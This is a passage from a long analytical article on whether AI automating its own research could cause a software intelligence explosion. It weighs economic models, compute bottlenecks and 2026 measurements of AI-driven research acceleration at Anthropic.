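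Jones's equation assumes that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli doubts this, as do Chan and colleagues. Tadepalli's own model separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Self-sustaining acceleration requires returns above 1 for both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI cannot do limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. The returns for capability came out much higher, at 3.45, so efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle.

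An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. The figure is close to half mostly because existing estimates of how fast AI software is becoming more efficient differ about tenfold. The fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced no explosions, while 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest progress did. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly describes the evidence for increasing returns as suggestive but highly uncertain, and recommends targeted experiments to improve it.

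### Why full automation is not enough

The equation assumes that AI does all the research, but even then progress slows if r is below 1. Full automation does, however, suddenly increase research effort, because a laboratory can run far more AI researchers than it could hire human ones. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, and guess that full automation might cut the doubling time to a month or two.

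Suppose it cuts the doubling time to one month and r is 0.7. The first doubling takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 32 times as efficient in ten months. After six doublings, which take roughly 14 months, the doubling time is back to six months and still rising. The laboratory has made three years of software progress at the old pace in little more than one year. That would be an enormous change, but progress has been slowing since the first month. Someone who saw only the initial jump could easily mistake it for an explosion.

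Full automation also doesn't ensure that research effort grows in proportion to efficiency, which the equation assumes. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of its links, and they judge it too weak at present to sustain an acceleration. Suppose a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds only half a per cent to research effort, perhaps because some of the gains reduce the computing power needed to train a system but not to run it. Then r has to exceed 2, instead of 1, for growth to accelerate, and the r = 2 example produces only steady exponential growth.

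Finally, r can change over time. It must eventually reach zero, because there must be some limit to what software can do on a fixed set of chips. If r were 2 for the first four doublings and 0.7 after that, the fifth doubling would take 3 months, the sixth 4 and the seventh more than 5. Eth and Davidson see no reason why the limit should lie only slightly above the first systems that can do all AI research, since those systems will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up. A long run of acceleration is therefore possible, but this argument is little guide to how fast r would fall during it.

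Davidson later estimated how much progress a software explosion might produce if full automation set one off. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives about a 60 per cent chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. These years are measured at the recent pace of progress, which came from software and computing power combined, so even three years would be a large gain from software alone.

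### The time round the loop

Jones's equation treats progress as continuous, so every tiny gain in efficiency immediately adds to the research workforce, which immediately starts finding further gains. In reality, a discovery adds to research only after engineers, or AI systems doing their job, have built it into a working system. Ord calls the time each loop takes the "generation time", and argues that most models of an intelligence explosion neglect it.

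He compares the process to the howl of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are so short that a continuous equation describes them well, but in AI research the steps may last months or years.

This makes infinite growth much harder to reach. Each round adds a finite amount to A, so A can become infinite by a certain date only if infinitely many rounds finish before then. The rounds must therefore shorten so quickly that their lengths add up to a finite total. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last, all of them fit into ten years. If every round takes at least a day, only finitely many fit into any finite period, however much each one achieves. Ord proves that singular growth requires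 both that the lengths of the rounds have a finite total and that the gains add up to infinity.

One of his comparisons shows how little the size of the gains matters to this result. In the first process, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A reaches 2, then 8, then 2,048 in under two years, and the next round multiplies it by a number with more than 600 digits. Yet A never becomes infinite, because the total length of the rounds grows without limit. In the second process, the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds just 1/n to A. A becomes infinite after about a century, but after two years it is only about 3. Singular growth can therefore be far slower, for a very long time, than growth that never becomes infinite.

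Even without any delay, growth can be faster than exponential and never become infinite. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another. Then dA/dt is proportional to A × log A, and log A grows exponentially. A might go from 10 to 100 in the first year, then to 10,000, then to 100 million, with the number of zeros doubling every year. Jones's equation cannot produce this pattern, because in that equation any growth that is faster than exponential becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord concedes that without delays the pattern needs rather special conditions. With rounds of fixed length, it happens whenever the gain per round grows more than in proportion to A.

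### The r = 2 example with delays

Readers who turn to Ord's paper should note that he uses the letter r for the exponent of A, which is 1.5 in this example. With no delay, the example reaches infinity after 41 months. Now suppose that a new version of the AI replaces the old one every three months, and that research effort stays at the old version's level in between. With A starting at 1, each round follows the rule

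new √A = old √A + 0.073 × old A

The gain in each round grows without limit, but the rounds never get shorter. Alternatively, suppose that each round doubles efficiency and takes as long as in the original example, except that no round can take less than three months. The doublings then take 12, 8.5, 6.0, 4.2 and 3 months, and every later one also takes 3. These are the values of A in each case, counting only finished rounds where there is a delay:

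| Month | No delay | A new version every three months | One doubling per round, three months at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 24 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 4 |
| 36 | 68 | 20 | 32 |
| 42 | infinite since month 41 | 73 | 128 |
| 48 | | 780 | 512 |
| 54 | | 370,000 | 2,048 |

With a new version every three months, growth keeps accelerating, but A is still finite at every date. This is an intelligence explosion as defined here, but not a singularity. For growth to keep accelerating, each round must improve efficiency by a larger factor than the last, and the version released in month 54 is about 50 times as efficient as the one before it. If a round can at most double efficiency, the acceleration ends after about two and a half years, and efficiency then grows 16-fold a year until something else stops it.

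Ord thinks this last pattern is quite plausible. He expects AI to shorten the loop from human speeds towards machine speeds, which would accelerate progress for a time. Once the loop could get no shorter, growth would settle at a much faster exponential rate and eventually level off. Some loops already take only seconds, such as when an AI system rewrites the software tools around it, but Ord expects such improvements to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Developing better ways to train a model takes months, and developing a new technology for making chips can take decades.

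Eth and Davidson are more hopeful about shortening the loop. If researchers make training 30 times as efficient, a laboratory could use a factor of three to finish sooner and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable system. Repeating this would make each training run shorter than the last, so they expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. That would work for a while, but bringing training time close to zero would take an endless series of such gains, which Eth and Davidson do not claim is available.

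In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord said that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. He does not find this especially reassuring, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

Ord's analysis also implies that to tell whether AI is on a path to infinity, we need to know how long each round of self-improvement takes and how much shorter it could get, as well as how fast AI is growing. If some measure of AI grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, Jones's equation would suggest a path to infinity. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would stay finite at every date. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading AI companies to report how long each round takes, especially for a model's main training and the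 reinforcement learning that follows.

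## Bottlenecks in computing power, experiments and human work

In Jones's equation, research effort is the number of researchers. But AI researchers need computing power both to run and to test their ideas, and for now they also need people to do the work they cannot do. If either stays scarce, a laboratory could run millions of AI researchers and still progress only a little faster.

### Complements and substitutes

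Suppose a bakery has one oven, which can bake 100 loaves an hour. If the owner hires ten more bakers, they can shape far more dough, but the bakery still produces at most 100 loaves an hour. Bakers and ovens are complements, because more of one is of little use without more of the other. Butter and margarine are closer to substitutes, since a baker who runs out of butter can make most cakes with margarine.

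Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If wages doubled relative to the price of computing, firms would use four times as much computing per employee at an elasticity of 2, about 1.4 times as much at 0.5, and no more than before at 0. When the elasticity is below 1, the inputs are complements and the scarce one limits output however plentiful the other becomes, whereas above 1 they are substitutes and adding more of either one can raise output indefinitely.

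Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the standard formula to AI research. If labour and computing have equal weight, computing stays fixed and today's pace of software progress is 1, the formula gives these speeds:

| Elasticity | 1,000 times the labour | 1,000,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
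| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

Economists have estimated an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. The same elasticity between labour and computing power in AI research would cap software progress at about six times today's pace, even if ideas did not get harder to find. Researchers at Epoch AI argued that this cap would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

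However, factory data are a poor guide to such a large change. In the studies behind these estimates, labour per unit of capital often varies by a factor of only about two, whereas in the table it rises at least a thousandfold. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms eventually find ways of working that suit the inputs they have. AI researchers might find such ways of working within weeks. Forethought estimates that the elasticity in AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1. Even at the bottom of that range, a thousand times as much labour would bring a tenfold speed-up.

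### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research directly. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company-year, they estimated the number of staff, their pay, the price of renting chips and the amount of computation used to train models. They then checked how far the companies had shifted towards computing as it became cheaper relative to staff.

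Whitfill and Wu's estimate of the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour depends on how they measure computing. When they used raw computing power, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which makes computing and labour strong substitutes. When they used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. A true elasticity cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

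Both estimates come from the same history. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, which is what we expect if the two are substitutes. But the amount of computation a frontier model needs grew faster than the price of computation fell. If computation becomes ten times cheaper while a frontier model needs a thousand times more of it, an experiment of that size becomes a hundred times more expensive. If companies spend a growing share of their budgets on something that is getting more expensive, they presumably find it hard to do without.

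Whether an explosion can happen on a fixed stock of chips depends on how easily labour can replace computing. If it can do so readily, the condition is still that r exceeds 1. Whitfill and Wu show that if the two are complements, progress keeps accelerating only if ideas get *easier* to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI. If the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, the condition is intermediate, and r must exceed 2 when labour and computing have equal weight.

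We can't tell from the data which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is also uncertain, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently. The lower figure would make the inputs complements, though it is too close to 1 to be sure. Even at 0.89, the formula behind the table would put the ceiling at more than 300 times today's pace.

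### How laboratories use their computing power

Experiments take up far more of a laboratory's computing than Whitfill and Wu assumed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth of that went to the final training runs for the models it released, and the rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models it did not release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, where final runs took 23 per cent of the spending at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the computation is probably somewhat smaller than their share of the cost.

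On these figures, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research computing as on final runs, rather than a third as much. Whitfill and Wu's estimates depend only on how the inputs changed, so a constant ratio of nine would not affect them, but both estimates could be wrong if the ratio rose or fell much over the decade.

Training a new model also takes time. Epoch AI assumes that the final run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 lasted between 90 and 165 days, on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A laboratory could do only two to four such runs a year, one after another, however many AI researchers it had.

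More chips could shorten the runs. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Even the largest and longest version of the GPT-4.5 run would take less than ten days if spread over all of them. But nobody can divide a run without limit, because each step of training starts from the result of the step before. A laboratory that wants a better model will also usually want a larger one.

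A better reply is that many improvements do not require training a new model from scratch. OpenAI built its first reasoning models, such as o1, by training existing models further, and Epoch AI assumes that this took 1 to 30 per cent of the computation used to train the originals. This allows several short rounds of improvement for each new model trained from scratch, but only as long as further training keeps improving the same model.

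### Smaller and better experiments

Better software can also reduce the computation each experiment needs. If it halves the computation needed to reach a given level of capability, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips. Labour and experiments then grow together, so it no longer matters whether one can replace the other, and the condition for acceleration is again that r exceeds 1.

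This fails if only experiments close to the size of the largest models are informative, because those models grow too. Forethought answers that the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's total AI computing power over the past ten years. The world could therefore run fewer and fewer experiments near that size, yet software progress did not slow down. This is good evidence that smaller experiments are also informative, but weaker evidence that the near-frontier ones hardly matter, since the number of researchers also grew enormously and may have made up for the shortage.

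A crux of the debate, according to Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, is whether discoveries made with small models also work in large ones. Tadepalli cites a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depended on the scale of the model. Researchers relying on a small experiment could therefore have badly misjudged some of the most valuable ideas. Laboratories can test an idea at several small sizes and extrapolate the trend, but they still need some large experiments to check that the trend continues.

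Researchers can also choose their experiments better. If one experiment in ten gives a useful result, and better judgement raises this to three in ten, the same chips produce three times as many useful results. Stopping hopeless experiments early saves more computing time. This is the strongest reply to the shortage of computing power, because it makes better use of the scarce input rather than adding more labour. Once every experiment is useful, though, any further gain has to come from asking more valuable questions.

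Taking the bottleneck into account, Forethought estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a very large software explosion, in which less than a year of software improvements alone would do as much for training as a 100,000-fold increase in computing power.

### One outstanding researcher or many ordinary ones

People admire exceptional researchers partly for their judgement about which experiments to run. Yet in Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implausibly implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Hiring more students does not help if none of them would ever think of the right idea.

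Forethought mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the top employee instead of the median one. Their median answer was six times as fast. To get the same effect by adding median researchers, a laboratory would need six times as many in Jones's equation if none of their work overlapped, and 36 times as many if k were 0.5. In a model where computing is scarce and the elasticity is 0.71, no number would be enough, because extra researchers could make progress at most 5.7 times as fast.

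Guesses from eight people are weak evidence, but they show how differences in human talent could matter to an intelligence explosion. Even when adding more researchers barely helps, better researchers may still help a great deal. This gives some support to the optimists who point to Turing or von Neumann, but the survey compares only humans, so it cannot show that an AI better than the best human researcher would bring another sixfold gain.

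### Tasks that AI cannot do

Tadepalli replaces the single count of researchers with a large set of research tasks, all of which people can do. AI's capability is the share of these tasks it can do, and its efficiency is how much research each unit of computing produces on them. A laboratory divides a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips for running AI among the tasks to get the most research done. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity he sets at 0.61. This research improves AI technology according to Jones's equation, and better technology raises both capability and efficiency.

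Suppose first that only AI's efficiency improves. It can do half the tasks, and it becomes so efficient that they take no time. Twice as many people can then work on each of the remaining tasks. Research output would double if no task could make up for another, and would rise about sixfold if the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.61. If AI could do 90 per cent of the tasks, the limits would be tenfold in the first case and about 370-fold in the second.

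If capability alone improves, research faces a different limit. Suppose the chips can do the work of 1,000 researchers and the laboratory employs 100 people. Total effort cannot exceed that of 1,100 researchers, even if AI learns to do almost everything. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so a workforce that cannot grow makes slower and slower progress.

Neither can make up for a shortage of the other, which is why the returns for both have to exceed 1.

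Tadepalli gets his returns of 1.07 by dividing the growth rate of efficiency, which he estimates at about 2.5-fold a year, by that of research staff, about 2.4-fold. The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four sources. Half the weight goes to one that measured how fast the computation needed to run a model with a fixed score on a science test was falling. That source alone would give returns of 1.36. Using only the gains that did not depend on scale from the study by Gundlach and colleagues would give 0.10.

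The result also depends on what counts as research effort. If it includes computing for experiments as well as staff, Tadepalli's figures imply that total inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year. The central estimate then falls from 1.07 to 0.8, and progress with a fixed stock of chips would slow.

**Capability.** There is no public list of every AI research task and who can do it, so Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He then estimates how much research time goes into tasks of different lengths, and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. This gives returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

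The best reply to the human-work bottleneck is that AI seems to be taking over tasks more than fast enough. But the 60 per cent figure comes from only 15 test tasks that took people more than four hours, none of them longer than 18.5 hours. METR's tasks also have a clearer scope than most real work, and a computer can score them. Tadepalli's estimate of the returns would have been about 1.4 if it had used all the tasks longer than an hour, or if it had assumed that no task could make up for another. With both changes it would have been about 0.5, so human work becomes the obstacle only when the two pessimistic assumptions are combined.

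In most of Tadepalli's simulations without an explosion, only efficiency improved too slowly. Capability alone improved fast enough in 37 per cent of all simulations, efficiency alone in 7 per cent, and neither in another 7 per cent. The remaining 49 per cent produced an explosion, but he warns that this figure is not the probability of one, because it depends on the ranges he chose for very noisy data.

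The model also leaves out the computing power that laboratories use for training and experiments. Its chips only run AI researchers, who never have to wait for a result. An explosion in the model could therefore stall in a real laboratory, which is a reason to think that 49 per cent is too high. Other simplifications may make the figure too low. In the model, AI can never do every task, and an AI that chooses research directions better than any person counts only as more efficient at that task.

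This last simplification brings back part of the problem Tadepalli set out to solve. Within any one task, his model still treats brilliant work as equivalent to adequate work done at lower cost. If first-year students can choose research directions at all, the model implies that enough of them can replace Radford at it. Tadepalli acknowledges this, but finds it easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole.

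### More chips

The simplest response to a shortage of computing power is to buy more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. Laboratories can also move chips from serving customers to research, but the one-time gain would not help for long. OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and customers in 2025, so it would have roughly doubled its research computing if it had stopped serving customers. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and $2.7 billion on serving customers that year, according to Epoch AI, so the same change would have increased its research computing by about two-thirds. Both companies would have lost revenue that helps pay for new chips.

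Buying chips can keep progress from slowing without making it accelerate. Suppose AI does all the research, k is 1 and r is 0.7, so that progress slows on a fixed stock of chips. If the stock doubles every year, efficiency in Jones's equation instead settles into doubling about every five months. That very fast pace would last only as long as the purchases continued.

Chips would add to the acceleration only if their own growth sped up, which is why Forethought treats AI's contributions to chip technology and chip production as further feedback loops. There is little sign of such a speed-up so far. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023.

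## What measurements of AI research show so far

Most estimates of the returns to research come from years when people did nearly all the research. Evidence about what happens when AI does a large share of it began to appear in the second half of 2026, and nearly all of that evidence concerns one company, Anthropic.

### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR worked. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of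 Anthropic's models.

METR concluded that, since October 2025, Anthropic had probably been improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

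Any such score raises the problem of scale that concerned Thorstad and Chalmers, but this one has a fairly natural unit. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each tenfold increase in training computation adds about 15 points to the Epoch index, and this gain has stayed roughly constant over many such increases. If Anthropic's version behaves similarly, doubling the rate at which the score rises is like doubling the percentage growth rate of computation, which is acceleration in the strict sense.

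When METR included models from all developers, progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the smaller figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do, which would make the combined scores less reliable than Anthropic's own.

METR is confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training computation. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Taken literally, this means that Anthropic would now be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, instead of 1.9 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent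 further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". This included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving, and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. METR was still free to state its main conclusions, so the doubling deserves to be taken seriously, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement about what caused it.

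### How much of the research AI does

In September Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research and development is done by Claude, its own AI model. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work. That figure was for August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents from July and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task. A separate Claude model then rated AI's involvement on a scale from AL0, no involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while people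 only supervise. None of the work reached AL5, but Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of it.

The rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months may exaggerate a steady improvement, because the measure counts only tasks on which AI passes a cut-off. If many tasks are about equally hard, AI may come close to leading all of them for months and then pass the cut-off on most of them at once. Another limitation is that Claude rated Claude's work. The share of tasks is also a poor guide to their importance. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

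The 26 per cent alone is too small to explain the doubled pace. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and the staff it freed moved to the remaining 74 per cent, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast, assuming every task was necessary. Most of the gain must therefore come from tasks that people and Claude do together, or from causes unrelated to Claude.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the measure as a way for the public to see how far AI is building its own successors. The measure tracks automation, which may or may not speed up AI progress.

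### A threshold met on expectations

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that its research had met an acceleration threshold in its safety policy (*Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The filing is part of the paperwork for selling shares to the public. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the threshold can be met in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company says it is not close to having.

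The other criterion, which Anthropic says it has met, is to observe or expect two years' worth of progress in one year. The baseline is the company's fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and it must seem likely that progress will accelerate even more if the trend continues.

Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and said it had not relied on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the decision concerned the direction of the company's research rather than a single model.

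It makes sense to count expectations because test scores show faster progress only months after the research behind it, so a safety measure that waits for the scores will arrive late. But Anthropic has not said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them, so nobody outside the company can judge the forecast.

In August Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by less than the threshold factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unpublished version of that report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. The uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

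### The strength of the loop

A threshold of this kind is about speed. Whether the speed-up can sustain itself depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to the research that produces the next one. In September Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of this from published figures. They multiply three quantities, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the result is greater than 1:

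return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency

The return to research, r, is set at 1 because the efficiency of AI software and the inputs to research have both been growing about threefold a year. The last quantity is 6.5, based on the relationship between computation and the Epoch index. The middle quantity must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

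Gaining a point through better software takes roughly a 15 per cent improvement in efficiency. If that point then adds 15 per cent to research effort, effort keeps pace with efficiency, and the next point takes as long as the last. If it adds less, each point takes longer. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so for progress not to slow, switching to the newer model would have to make the company's research 15 per cent more productive.

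Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain since February 2025, when Anthropic released its first coding agent and studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model released then. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded, which is well below 15 per cent.

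Almost every number in this calculation is soft. The return to research is especially uncertain, because estimates of how fast software efficiency is growing differ widely. If everything else stays the same, the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list would change the requirement as follows:

| Growth in software efficiency per year | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per point |
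|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the figure they use) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9 per cent would be enough. But research inputs may now be growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

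The fourfold gain is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and found that a similar staff survey provided little evidence, partly because it had too few respondents and too few answer options. Earlier METR research had also shown that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions. Technical workers in METR's own survey reported gains between 1.4-fold and twofold.

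Higher productivity among researchers also raises research effort less than proportionately, because research depends on computing for experiments as well as on labour. If the two had equal weight, a fourfold gain in labour would only double research effort, and the gain per point would be about 4 per cent instead of 9.

However, both figures are averages over more than a year, and the value of a point has been rising. If it had risen steadily from zero, an average of 9 per cent would put the latest point at about 18 per cent, above the threshold. This is why Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but do not rule out that it could be soon.

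### Faster progress that cannot sustain itself

METR's doubling is consistent with a loop that is too weak, because METR measured progress while Anthropic was adding staff and chips. The 15 per cent threshold concerns what would happen if Anthropic stopped adding them.

A weak loop multiplies the effect of growing inputs. Suppose the loop has 0.6 of the strength it needs, which is what 9 per cent out of 15 amounts to. New staff and chips raise capability by 1 per cent. The better AI adds enough research to raise it by another 0.6 per cent, which leads to another 0.36 per cent, and so on. The total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 2.5 per cent. If the company keeps adding staff and chips at a steady rate, progress eventually settles at two and a half times the pace it would have without any feedback:

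| Strength of the loop, as a fraction of what it needs | Eventual pace, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 1 or more | never settles |

At every loop strength below 1, progress would slow if the staff and chips stopped growing. A company could therefore meet Anthropic's speed threshold with a loop only half as strong as an intelligence explosion requires. The table is only a rough guide to what METR measured, because it assumes the loop has kept the same strength long enough for the pace to settle.

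The table also shows that the same increase has a larger effect closer to the threshold. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 barely changes the pace, but going from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it, from five times to ten. A loop could therefore make AI progress much faster without ever becoming self-sustaining.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the doubling, using it to estimate how much faster AI is making Anthropic's researchers. Capability depends on software and training computation, and only software progress has sped up. If each had contributed half of past progress, software would now have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and causes of the speed-up, Cotra estimates that software is improving two to three times as fast as before.

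Finding software improvements in turn takes both labour and experiments. If the two have equal weight and experiments have not sped up, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or fourfold to ninefold. She raises this to about tenfold because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold gain from the company's internal models, surprisingly close to her estimate.

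Cotra's estimate depends heavily on how well labour can replace computing. If the elasticity of substitution between them were 0.71, close to the value economists have found in manufacturing, making software progress two to three times as fast would take 5 to 23 times as much labour. That range doesn't account for the easy ideas running out.

Even a gain this large for researchers may fall short of the threshold. With equal weights, twelve times as much labour raises research effort about 3.5-fold. Spread over 16 points, that is about 8 per cent per point. The internal models are probably more than 16 points ahead of the starting model, which would make the gain per point smaller. However, the latest points may raise research effort by more than the average.

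Cotra thinks that simply extrapolating the acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year. That would require AI's help to researchers to keep growing fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. The doubling alone does not show that this will happen, because METR's main figure compares the average speed before October 2025 with the average speed after, and a single jump from one steady pace to another could produce the doubling.

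Cunningham and colleagues describe one way such a jump could end. Suppose that half of the computation needed to train a model goes to a process that AI is good at improving, and half to one it cannot improve. If AI makes the first process a hundred times as efficient, the total falls only from 100 units to 50.5. Progress would be fast while the first half was shrinking and then stall. They call this a "growth spurt", and expect AI to help most where checking whether a change has worked takes few resources, such as making finished models run more efficiently.

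### Naam's case and Patel's

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is to sustain itself. He used the model of Cunningham and colleagues, whose own figures imply that it would have to be only about 1.7 times as strong. The model is very sensitive to its inputs. Replacing the fourfold gain reported at Anthropic with the 1.4-fold to twofold gains from METR's survey would alone mean that the loop had to be three to seven times as strong as it is.

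Naam also argues that maintaining the present pace takes exponentially more resources and may require better AI. Cotra agrees on the second point, since in her calculation AI's help has to keep growing to hold progress at its new speed. Naam still expects AI to improve incredibly fast compared with almost any other technology.

He also argued in September that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR reported such a sign less than six weeks later. A loop with only a tenth to a fifth of the necessary strength would eventually raise the pace by 11 to 25 per cent. An increase of that size fits the lowest of METR's estimates, but not a near doubling that is mostly due to AI.

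Patel (2026) takes the opposite view. Earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* he explains why he now expects it by 2030. He thinks AI systems will match the best human AI researchers in at most a couple of years, and that automating the research will then compress a great deal of progress into a single year.

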